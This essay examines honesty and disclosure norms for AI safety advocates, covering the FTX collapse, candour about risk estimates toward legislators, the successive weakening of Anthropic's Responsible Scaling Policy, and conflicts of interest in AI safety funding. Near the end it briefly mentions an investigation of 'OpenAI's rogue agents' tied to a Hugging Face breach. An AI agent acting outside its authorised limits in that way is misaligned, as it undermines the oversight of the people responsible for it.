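Christiano knew that present choices do not change what people believed in the past, but he defended pretending that they do as a good approximation. People form their expectations from past dealings with you and with others like you, from your reputation, from reasoning about what you would do, and from your manner, and being trustworthy improves all of these somewhat. He also relied on updateless decision theory, an unusual theory of choice that says to follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to before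 learning your situation. In a standard example, a hitchhiker stranded in the desert can be rescued only by a driver who will take him to town if she expects him to pay on arrival. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. But if she can read him well, he gets the lift only if he is the kind of person who will pay.

Christiano argues that a wrongdoer gains nothing from secrecy, even when an act will almost certainly stay hidden. If the chance of discovery is 5% rather than 50%, he expects people who find out to react about ten times as strongly, which leaves the expected penalty the same (0.05 × 10 = 0.5 × 1). He expects this partly because a deterrent has to be larger when detection is rarer, and partly because each discovery is rarer evidence about how someone behaves unobserved. A commenter objected that people usually can't tell how likely a wrongdoer thought discovery was, and doubted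 that they adjust their anger so precisely.

Penalties also have a ceiling, which is a bigger problem for frauds as large as this one. If the penalty is already ruin and decades in prison when the odds of discovery are even, nobody can make it ten times harsher to compensate for lower odds. And a person willing to stake everything at 51% has already accepted the risk of ruin. The remaining consequentialist reason against fraud is the harm to everyone else, including the customers and the honest people who share the fraudster's cause. A consequentialist ought to count this harm, but that doesn't protect anyone from a consequentialist who miscalculates it.

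Christiano's rule also allows exceptions. He wrote that he weighs his promises like any other consideration, and that he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. Rigid promise-keeping seemed to him too demanding, and also too narrow, because an ally who keeps only the literal terms of a promise isn't much use. One reader suggested protecting secrets more honestly by also declining to answer some harmless questions, so that a refusal reveals nothing.

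About six years later, Christiano commented that he still broadly endorsed the essay but was less sure of its foundations. He had once thought that principles like the essay's needed to be justified by their consequences. He now gave more weight to other moral intuitions, and said that his attempts to derive them all from consequences had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error". He had also become mostly unwilling to retaliate against people who wronged him, though the original essay allowed retaliation.

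*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an essay from August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, explains why other people care about someone's reasons for behaving well. It describes two excellent surgeons in a city short of organs. Neither would kill a patient for organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too high. Most people would prefer Andrew, since Bob might miscalculate, or might one day realize that nobody would find out. The essay concludes that consequentialists who want people's trust should try to acquire a real aversion to such acts. It adds that people may distrust even Christiano's kind of integrity if someone holds it only as a means to an end, but that a consequentialist could come to value integrity for its own sake.

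Commenters asked why Bob would not simply pretend to be Andrew. The answer was that pretending is hard because people can partly read each other's motives. FTX casts some doubt on that answer. Bankman-Fried discussed his moral views in public at length, and experienced investors, journalists and philanthropists still trusted him with their money or reputations. Some people had early doubts, but too few acted on them to stop him. People may be good at judging the character of friends and colleagues but bad at judging a public figure, whom most of them know only through interviews.

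### Silence and peer pressure

Ngo raised a different problem in a footnote to *What just happened?*. He thought Christiano's conclusions were reasonable for dealings between individuals, but doubted they could show when someone ought to speak up in public. His example is an employee deciding whether to criticise their company. Following the rule, the employee might compare being known as someone who doesn't criticise their employer with being known as someone who does. If everyone knew that the employee never criticised the company, nobody would take their silence for approval. The damage occurs when people don't know this and trust the company partly because a respected person works there and has raised no complaint.

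Pretending that everyone knows makes a broken promise look worse, because it takes into account the trust the promise-breaker would lose. But it can make silence look better, because it removes the false impression that makes silence harmful. Someone applying the rule carefully could still catch the problem by asking how much their plan depends on outsiders being mistaken, though Christiano's central test does not lead directly to that question. He also wanted to be someone whom others would be "predictably glad to have interacted with", and people who relied on a misleading silence would not be glad. A simple repair would be for people who have decided not to comment on their employer to say so publicly, which would make the rule's assumption true.

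Ngo had Christiano in mind. He could find no critical statement that Christiano had made about OpenAI while working there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo said that he and most of his safety colleagues had done no better, but he singled out Christiano because Christiano had been the most influential.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger who endorsed something similar to Christiano's rule, thought the rule left out integrity of character. In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman (2017) asked how it would apply to someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis, if their neighbours would be appalled to find out. Christiano had replied that the person need only imagine the neighbours knowing that they would act subversively if they were a dissident, not that they actually were one. Hoffman answered that the Nazis would punish people for that too, because conformist groups distrust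 anyone who stops to think before going along. Integrity that consists of meeting other people's expectations fails when those people demand something terrible.

This objection matters for small, close-knit movements and companies. The "everyone" in Christiano's rule includes a customer on the other side of the world, but people find it easier to imagine the disappointment of colleagues they eat lunch with, who may share their appetite for risk.

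Hoffman's alternative starts with keeping beliefs separate from wishes. When he was running late to meet a friend, he used to underestimate how late he would be, because an optimistic estimate made him look better. He improved by letting go of the original meeting time and imagining how the journey would go if he didn't hurry. He then often arrived before his revised estimate. An executive who needs to know whether a company can repay its customers faces the same difficulty with much more at stake, and will judge badly if unwilling to accept that it can't.

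### Warnings in print before the collapse

These rules had been published years before FTX failed, so advocates can't say that nobody had thought of them. Yudkowsky's essay was fourteen years old by then, and Christiano's was six. A commenter on the essay about the two surgeons pointed out that the philosopher Derek Parfit had covered its argument well in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

Karnofsky (2022) gave the most direct warning on 2 September 2022, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that it is dangerous to maximise anything unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing to maximise, and effective altruists try to maximise the good, which they cannot define or measure precisely. He thought the movement's core ideas were therefore a constant temptation to do harm and gave too little guidance on how to resist it. In his view, the movement had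 mostly avoided trouble because its members had good judgment and disliked extremes. That protection might not last as the movement grew, so he wanted members to keep adding pluralism and moderation. Karnofsky wrote as an insider who funded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

FTX collapsed two months later. Karnofsky then said he would keep most of the essay but make the part about avoiding the pitfalls less reassuring. He also said he was not really sure what to do about the problem.

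On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if people there had deceived customers and committed fraud, they had abandoned the movement's principles. He said the movement had stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he must have thought himself above such limits. As evidence, MacAskill quoted his book *What We Owe the Future*, published that August, where he had written that calculations justifying harmful acts by their good results are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it leads to the best outcome. The second claim goes further than Yudkowsky's position, because it allows that fraud could be wrong even if it worked.

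MacAskill was right that the principles were already in print. Other effective altruists cited them immediately, and a forum post of 10 November, which cited Yudkowsky's essay, said in its title that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. But Karnofsky's diagnosis explains more. A movement can publish sound rules and still attract people who take its central idea literally and ignore the qualifications. MacAskill also had a personal reason to prefer an account that blamed one man, since he had encouraged Bankman-Fried's career plan and advised his fund.

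Evidence from the trial suggests that Bankman-Fried knew the rules but did not accept them. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he considered himself a utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise total well-being. She said he thought that utilitarian justifications for rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most utility. If she was right, he had already encountered and rejected the kind of argument that Yudkowsky and Christiano made. Both tried to persuade people who care only about results that honesty produces better ones, so they had little to offer someone who had considered that case and found it unconvincing.

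The failure at FTX shows that publishing a rule is a weak safeguard when the person it is meant to restrain decides whether to accept it. In the terms used earlier, these rules were advice, and nobody outside Bankman-Fried's control was checking whether he followed them. One failure doesn't show that the rules are useless, since they may have stopped other people from committing frauds that nobody will ever hear about.

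Ngo also thinks the movement looked at the wrong evidence of character. Effective altruists often treat large donations and personal sacrifices, such as being vegan, as signs that someone deserves trust. Bankman-Fried was a vegan who promised to give away nearly all of his fortune. Ngo concludes that altruism and integrity are very different, and that standing up to powerful people when few others will is much better evidence of integrity. This test is useful for an employee or a grantee but harder to apply to a billionaire, who has few people above him to stand up to.

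### The case for an ordinary crime

Philosophy may also have had little to do with the fraud. People with no interest in ethics have often taken clients' money to cover losses, hidden the shortfall and hoped to repay it before anyone noticed. Much of what Bankman-Fried did fits that pattern. Neumeister reports that the appeals court described him as using FTX as a "personal piggy bank" to pay for real estate, political contributions and investments. He falsified records, and Kaplan found that he repeatedly committed perjury at his trial. A sincere but reckless altruist might do all of this, but so might someone who wanted wealth and status and hoped to avoid prison.

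Bankman-Fried himself gave this view some support. Within days of the collapse, in messages that the journalist Kelsey Piper published in Vox, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Ellison's testimony about his reasoning and his own answer to Cowen point the other way. None of this is very good evidence of motive. Bankman-Fried was an accomplished liar, Ellison was testifying under a cooperation agreement, and someone's answer to a hypothetical game about planets may reveal more about which arguments they like than about what they will do with real money.

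Both explanations could be true. Bankman-Fried might have taken the money for ordinary reasons and used philosophy to feel better about it, or philosophy might have weakened his reluctance to take it. We can't tell which, because we can't observe what he would have done without effective altruism. It is easier to establish that his reputation as an altruist helped him, because it gave people a reason to believe he wanted the money for others.

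Advocates need ordinary financial and corporate controls whether the FTX fraud was an ordinary crime or the result of a philosophy, because an auditor can discover that deposits are missing without knowing why someone took them. These controls include separate accounts for customers' money, independent auditors and a board able to overrule the founder. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen a more complete failure of such controls. If philosophy was to blame, advocates have an additional reason to teach the rules against naive consequentialism and to be wary of anyone who enjoys arguing their way past them.

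## Honesty about beliefs and keeping public commitments

At a minimum, honesty requires AI safety advocates not to lie. Nobody in the field defends lies like Bankman-Fried's, who told FTX's customers that their money was safe after he had moved it elsewhere. Advocates with influence usually face less obvious choices, such as whether to tell a senator that the bill they support is far weaker than the one they want. Honesty may also require them to avoid creating false impressions, to say how large they think the risk is even if they lose access as a result, and to announce when they have changed their minds.

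### Lies and false impressions

Yudkowsky calls the rule against ever saying anything false the "wizard's code". In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), he argues that it suits people who are quick with words and have unusually tolerant friends, but that others can't always avoid falsely answering "Fine" when someone asks how they are. Refusing to answer isn't a general solution, because saying "I can't confirm or deny that" gives a secret away unless the speaker also says it when they have nothing to hide. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can do this consistently, because there are too many situations in which they might have had something to hide. That counts against a reader's suggestion to Christiano of declining some harmless questions as cover.

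Yudkowsky proposes instead that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and that before lying they ask whether they would publicly defend lying in such a case if asked about it as a hypothetical. He also proposes that they be completely honest about when they would lie, which he calls meta-honesty.

Being open about when they would withhold information or lie suits people in institutional posts, who often have legitimate secrets. A government official who has tested an unreleased AI model can't reveal the results. But the official can say in advance, "I will refuse to comment on some tests, and I would never call a model safe to prevent a panic." Journalists then know what a refusal means and how far they can trust a reassurance. Openness about lying is not enough, though. An advocate could admit to misleading opponents for a good cause and then do it, so the ordinary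 standard of honesty is still the main safeguard.

Yudkowsky thought one advantage of the wizard's code was that people who keep asking themselves whether each sentence is literally true get better at noticing their own half-truths. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to his essay, points out that ordinary language is so ambiguous that a speaker can often find some sense in which a misleading sentence is true. For example, if nobody has tested whether a company's model helps people build weapons, the company can truthfully say it has seen no evidence that it does. A useful rule therefore has to cover what listeners will predictably believe as well as the literal words.

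### Telling policymakers how large the risk is

Leahy and Alfour took this further in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They described how some people who work on AI safety believe that AI development should stop but think a stop is politically impossible. These people argue for a modest measure instead, and keep quiet about their real view for fear of sounding extreme. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leads listeners to believe something false. They also thought it was bad strategy, since each advocate who stays silent makes the view look more eccentric and makes it harder to express.

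*On lies and liars*, a follow-up, describes readers who objected that a lie of omission isn't a lie. One of them argued that courts would not need to ask witnesses for "the whole truth" if leaving things out already counted as lying. But courts ask for it because an incomplete account can mislead a jury as badly as a false one. Still, the comparison shows that the duty to volunteer everything applies only on particular occasions, plausibly including giving evidence to a legislature but not small talk with a legislator's aide.

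A better reply is that tailoring a message to an audience isn't deceit. An engineer who asks a city council to pay for a bridge will talk about cost and traffic, and may leave out her opinion that the road network is badly planned. The councillors would hardly feel cheated if they learned her opinion later. Similarly, an advocate can tell a senator who worries about China that a security rule would protect American models from theft, provided the advocate believes it.

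This argument justifies the choice of topic, but not leaving people with a wrong idea of what you think about the question they are deciding. Suppose the senator asks whether the bill would make AI safe. An advocate who thinks there would still be a 30% chance of catastrophe would mislead the senator by answering that the bill would be an important step, even though that is true.

Karnofsky and Christiano showed in October 2023 that people can promote a compromise without hiding that it is one. Both were promoting responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company says in advance which dangerous capabilities would require it to add safeguards or stop. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by AI with its own goals at between 10% and 90% if developers built such systems soon and in the current way. He said he would have the world pause immediately if it were up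 to him. He supported scaling policies partly because people who thought the risk was small or distant could support them too. He also worried that others might think he opposed stronger measures because he wasn't advocating them, and he disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) was similarly open about the limits of what he was promoting. He estimated that a very good policy could cut the risk tenfold, but thought this would still leave a lot of risk. He also thought people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it had a 1% chance of causing human extinction.

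This openness let readers question his position. One commenter, who held a similar view of the danger, asked how far Karnofsky's conflicts of interest explained his preference for scaling policies over an immediate pause. Another asked why he had been so quiet since the release of GPT-4 that March. But a forum post mostly reaches people who read the forum. An advocate who publishes a frightening estimate there and gives a reassuring one in a Senate office has not been candid with the audience that matters more. It is a bad sign if the advocate would not want the senator to read the post.

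An advocate can lose a meeting or a job by being candid, but calculated messages have drawbacks too. *Deep honesty* argues that capable people are especially likely to notice a disingenuous sales pitch and have little reason to mention it, so the speaker loses their support without finding out. The essay accepts a shallower honesty with people who are content with it, such as a border official who doesn't need to understand the subject of a conference. It is hard to say whether an advocate in politics loses more through candour or through calculation, because officials who stop returning calls seldom explain why.

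Estimates of risk also go out of date, so an honest advocate has to revise them in public. Karnofsky noted that he had not favoured a pause a few years earlier. He changed his mind because existing models already gave researchers plenty to study, and because he could no longer rule out that a slightly larger one would be dangerous. Ngo wants people to say publicly what would change their minds. In *What just happened?*, he accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how AI improves with scale. When he saw evidence against this, he marked the claim as retracted but left it in the essay.

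### What Anthropic said about the frontier

A broken promise can harm the people who relied on it, just as a false statement of belief can. The longest-running dispute about a promise in AI safety is whether Anthropic's founders told funders and staff that the company would not advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has built.

Anthropic's public record is mixed. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chosen not to release it then. Ngo gives the company credit for letting ChatGPT come out first. But in April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far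 ahead for anyone to catch. In March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised that its largest model beat its rivals on most of the common tests.

The alleged promise is hearsay. After the Claude 3 launch, people on the forum LessWrong said they had understood that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. Some of them said that Moskovitz, an early investor in the company, had got this impression from Amodei. These second-hand accounts of private conversations don't establish what words Amodei used or what conditions he attached. Ngo assumes in his essay that Amodei had such an intention but cites no document.

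The documents therefore don't prove that Anthropic broke a promise, though they do show that it gave the public and its investors quite different ideas of its plans. Ngo adds that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the change in strategy, and suspects that employees got used to it gradually. But employees who had never heard of such a promise would not have resigned either. If Amodei did give private assurances, the funders who relied on them also made a mistake by not asking for them in writing.

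### How the scaling policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a much better test, because every version is public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It said each developer should specify what level of capability it could handle safely and when going further would be too dangerous. It also warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risk.

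Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter ones for more dangerous models. ASL-3, for example, covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

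Christiano listed four features of the original policy that he found particularly valuable. Anthropic later removed or weakened all four, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes.

| What Christiano valued in 2023 | What Anthropic did | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specific test results that would trigger ASL-3 | October 2024: replaced them with a broader argument that a model is far enough from the danger level | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
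| A concrete goal for preventing theft of ASL-3 models | May 2025: excluded theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger is many people using an unguarded one |
| A duty to define ASL-4 and its tests before going beyond ASL-3 | March 2025: dropped the duty | Dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels |
| An outline of ASL-4, including security against hostile states | February 2026: made such protections a recommendation for the whole industry | One company can't achieve them alone |

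Some of these reasons are good. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and a company that kept using bad ones to honour a promise would not make anyone safer. But the timing of the change on insiders is awkward, because Anthropic made it in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also changed a rule after breaking it. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it, but outsiders could not tell from it what the company would do if keeping a promise required a large sacrifice.

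In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its general promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger level, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the think tank RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible". Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

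Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more explicit about what keeping the promise would have required. By then he worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite. He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger levels within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. He thought that would be a bad idea for Anthropic while others carried on. He also believed the old commitments put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Hard promises have this drawback because they give a company a reason to avoid finding dangers that would force it to stop.

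Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures before going further. Neither promise applies when the race is close and competitors lack strong safety measures.

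Anthropic replaced the old promise mostly with commitments to be candid. It now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to say so when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed the reports and the roadmap in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, although both rely largely on what the company chooses to tell people. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that nobody would follow in practice, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

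Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. In a July 2026 revision, it clarified that the second condition does not hold when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The clarification is defensible because Anthropic wants this condition to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But the same definition determines when both promises to delay apply and when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so narrowing it can postpone all of these duties at once.

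### Whether a promise that its author can revise binds anyone

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. In 2023, Christiano thought that publication and board approval were much better than nothing, but that effective independent oversight would be better still.

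Karnofsky notes that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so on his account the rewrite broke no literal promise. But he concedes that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it could not control, according to the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. By the standard that forbids false impressions, letting people believe this for more than two years was a more serious fault than rewriting the policy.

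METR had proposed a more honest exception at the start. A developer could continue despite the danger if others were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the risk, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers that language too strong, because he expects a long period in which nobody can show whether the risk is low or high. The current policy keeps a milder version, which requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous.

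A revisable promise can still affect behaviour. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Nonbinding goals can also help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a January 2027 deadline for building an automated system to find weaknesses in its safeguards, and finished in October 2026. Both examples come from Anthropic or its staff, and neither required the company to give up its competitive position. Keeping the promise to stop would have required that, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due.

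Advance notice would make such a withdrawal harder. Anthropic could tighten the policy immediately but publish any weakening 90 days before it took effect, and keep the old rules for models already in training. Employees, investors and legislators could then object while the old promise still applied. Karnofsky mainly objects that rigid commitments can force a company to do things that turn out to be bad for safety. A notice period largely addresses this, because the company could still correct a mistake, though more slowly. California's SB 53 is weaker because it gives large developers 30 days to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, so the explanation can come after the change.

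Requiring outside consent to any weakening of the policy would bind the company more tightly. The trust already approves the choice of outside reviewers, a power it gained in April 2026, and Anthropic could also give it a veto over such changes. But the trustees depend on the company's briefings. A regulator or an independent standards body would be further removed from Anthropic and could hold its competitors to the same rule, which would address the company's main reason for giving up its promise.

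Anthropic can also act cautiously without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's current policy lets it pause whenever it thinks fit, but also lets it end a voluntary pause without giving people outside the company a say in when.

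## Disclosure of affiliations and funding

Karnofsky included a note about his wife's financial interests when he made his case for scaling policies. The note didn't make his argument any better or worse, but readers who saw it knew where to look harder. Most people can't check an expert's reasoning on AI, so they have to decide how far to trust the expert. They may trust too much if they don't know who pays the expert or what financial interests the expert's spouse has.

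An advocate's ties can involve money, employment, family or membership of a movement, and different people need to know about them at different times. Before approving a grant, a foundation's decision-makers need to know if the person recommending it is engaged to somebody at the recipient. A Senate aide needs to know who pays the analyst giving a briefing, preferably at the start of the meeting. Newspaper readers need the information in the article itself, because few will come back to see a note the editor adds a week later.

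### What American law requires

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who contact members of Congress, their staff or senior officials on behalf of a paying client or employer. Someone counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one such contact and, over three months, spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than about $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm must register a client that pays it more than about $3,500. The forms go to the House and the Senate, and the public can read them. *Lobbying Registration* (2025), from the Washington lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, is a typical example.

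These thresholds leave out a lot of influence. A think-tank researcher who spends one day a fortnight in Senate offices falls below the one-fifth threshold, and the foundation that funds the researcher has nothing to register. The Act also exempts committee testimony and written answers to an official's specific questions, which are two of the main ways AI experts advise Congress.

Conflict-of-interest law is stricter but covers fewer people. An executive branch employee commits a crime by taking part in a specific matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, or an organisation where they are a director. The law would ordinarily bar Christiano from working on matters involving OpenAI at the Commerce Department even if he had not promised to recuse himself. Senior officials also publish their investments and outside positions, while many junior ones file reports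 that only ethics officials see.

Outsiders generally may not supplement a federal official's salary, except when the official is an expert on loan. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone from a university or an approved nonprofit, which may keep paying them. The expert is still subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law.

That law doesn't apply to congressional staff, so an expert on an outside salary, such as a Horizon fellow, works under different rules in a senator's office than in an agency. Each chamber sets its own rules. The Senate requires supervisors to report anyone who works for them on an outside salary and who pays it. House ethics guidance allows outside-funded fellows if their duties don't benefit the sponsor beyond educating the fellow. That condition is hard to apply when the sponsor's whole purpose is to help Congress understand AI.

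Donors have more privacy. Private foundations must list their grants on public tax returns, but most other American nonprofits don't have to publish their donors' names. This also protects opponents of AI regulation. Leading the Future, a pro-industry political group, has an affiliate called Build American AI that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI had insisted that its president, Greg Brockman, donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity. But the affiliate's executive director said that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". Transformer has an interest in this dispute, since its money comes mainly from Coefficient Giving.

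### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

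Few foundations would publish so frank a note, and critics of the grant have relied on it ever since. The note disclosed a serious conflict of interest, but not how the foundation had protected the decision from it. It also went out of date when Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI and both siblings became vice-presidents there, which gave Karnofsky closer ties to the company's management than the note described.

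The foundation soon stopped publishing such notes by default. Naik's *Open Philanthropy Project* lists a 31 March 2017 post on the grant and a 30 August post on the new policy. Under Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, staff who investigate grants must tell the decision-makers about any relevant relationship before approval, and should lean towards openness if unsure. The foundation also removed most of its old notes from its website, but kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the grant.

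Open Philanthropy argued that its investigators know some applicants because they know their fields well, so banning grants with a personal connection would rule out some of its best opportunities. It stopped publishing these connections partly because some disclosures intruded needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. This concern is reasonable, since a junior researcher who once dated a grant officer has good reason not to want strangers reading about it.

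Deleting the old notes is harder to justify. They were already public, and without them outsiders can't easily study whether friends of the staff received more money than strangers did. Internal disclosure also works only if somebody without the tie makes the decision. In the OpenAI case, the head of the foundation had the closest ties, and his subordinates were badly placed to overrule him. Only the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, clearly could. The foundation could protect most people's privacy by publishing a note without names, saying, for example, that an employee had a close relationship with a manager at the recipient and took no part in the decision.

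The foundation has been more open about money. It publishes a database of its grants, so anyone can find out in a few minutes that it funds Redwood Research. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* found the Redwood grant there, listed under technical AI safety. One of Redwood's researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two people from METR, investigating the Hugging Face breach.

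That may become harder as new donors arrive. TNW points out that the next wave of money will come from shares in the AI companies that the grantees examine. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, although Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." If Anthropic shareholders give through Coefficient and Coefficient pays for an investigation of OpenAI, a record that lists only Coefficient as the funder will not show the conflict of interest. Coefficient would need to name the donors behind each large grant, or at least say whether they own shares in an AI company.

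### Anthropic and the effective altruist label

In March 2025, Wired published a profile of Anthropic that touched on its connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was not an expert on effective altruism and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

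Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were much closer than those remarks suggest. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the movement's largest funders, and all three invested early in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust then had three members: the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Karnofsky, who also co-founded GiveWell, had joined Anthropic that January. The company did not announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025) after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile.

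Many effective altruists objected to the Wired quotes because they thought a reader new to the subject would conclude that Anthropic and the movement had little to do with each other. They didn't object to Anthropic's leaders rejecting the name. Some critics also quoted the wedding website of Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky, which expressed excitement about effective altruism in 2017. Others thought this was unfair, and it was also unnecessary because the professional record already showed the connection.

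An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist agreed that the quotes were misleading in isolation, but said that a journalist can make almost anyone look evasive by picking their most awkward sentences. Effective altruists are also among Anthropic's harshest critics, so calling it "an EA company" would mislead people too.

People have good reasons to decline a label. One writer in *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* compares the movement to Christianity, whose factions share some beliefs but have very different cultures. A liberal Episcopalian talking to someone who has only heard of Mormons might avoid the word "Christian" because the listener would get the wrong idea. People also change their minds, and they don't have to keep a label for beliefs they no longer hold.

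People can decline the label without playing down the history. Daniela Amodei could have said, "Several of us were involved early on and some of my colleagues still are, but I don't call myself one." That would have let her describe her own beliefs while giving readers an accurate picture. The AFP report that eNCA carried in November 2026 blurs the same distinction. Its text describes Dario Amodei as distancing himself from the movement, which he is entitled to do, while a photo caption claims that he "now denies any link". Such a denial would be false, but the article doesn't quote him making it, so the caption is poor evidence that he did.

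*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is sixteen times what Coefficient has given away in its history. Safety groups that hope for some of this money have a reason to criticize Anthropic less and its competitors more, however their staff describe their affiliations. A group that comments on AI companies should therefore disclose whether it has received or is seeking money from Anthropic's founders or employees.

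The stock market listing has already forced Anthropic to disclose some facts. Its filed exhibits show that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Securities rules also require companies to report transactions above $120,000 in which an executive's close relatives have a material interest, which can include a spouse's salary. Anthropic could hire its president's husband quietly while it was private, but that would be much harder now.

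### Reporters on a donor's payroll

AI safety donors now fund some journalism, although journalists are usually the ones who expose undisclosed funding. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, trains reporters and places them in newsrooms. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows take a three-month course and then spend nine months at an outlet such as CBS News, TIME or MIT Technology Review. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

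Manifund's database of public AI safety grant records lists about $26 million in grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient gave 89% of the total and Tallinn 8%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave $150,000, or less than 1%.

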